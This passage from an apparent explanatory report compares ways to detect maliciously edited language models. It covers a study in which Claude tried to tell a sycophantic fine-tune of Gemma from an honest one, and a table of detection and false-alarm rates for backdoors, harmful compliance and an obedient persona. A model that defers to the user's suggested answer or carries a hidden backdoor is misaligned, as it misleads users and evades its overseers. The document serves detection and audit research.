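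*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) applied a similar test to sycophancy. It fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, on the same questions. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other learned to give whatever answer the user suggested. Anthropic's Claude then had to work out which was which. The size of the weight difference didn't help. But in one model, attention heads in the late layers copied answer labels much more strongly, as a model would need to do to repeat the letter a user had suggested. An honest model also has to output a letter, so Claude's confidence was only 0.70 to 0.75.

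### How do these methods compare with capability tests?

The table sets the main results beside capability testing. The figures measure different things, so they don't form a ranking.

| Method | Access needed | Edits tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Answers from both models | Deference edits and many others | Losses range from none to over 20 points | Harmless fine-tunes cause similar losses |
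| Zhong and Raghunathan | Both sets of weights, ordinary conversations | Backdoors, forgotten subjects | 67–100% of triggered responses; 36–95% on forgotten subjects | Under 1%; up to 1.8% |
| Minder and colleagues | Both sets of weights | False facts, bad advice and other narrow training | Subject identified for 91% of models | Not measured |
| Bao and colleagues | Both sets of weights, reference copies | Harmful compliance, backdoors | AUROC 0.911 to 1.000; 0.721 on backdoors | No fixed threshold |
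| Egler and colleagues | Training data, answers from both models | Eight attacks, one with an obedient persona | 56.2% of attacks | 1% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversations with the suspect | Deference and 13 other behaviours | Deference: 27% with chat, 64% with Petri | Not measured |

In the invented example of a platform where attackers have altered 1% of the models, about one benchmark flag in 40 was correct. If Egler and colleagues' agent kept its detection and false-alarm rates there, more than one flag in three would be correct. But its false-alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

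Neither capability tests nor these methods can show whether someone had permission to make an edit. If a company and an intruder made the same change to two copies of a model, the copies could have nearly identical weights, and only records of who trained and approved each one would tell them apart.
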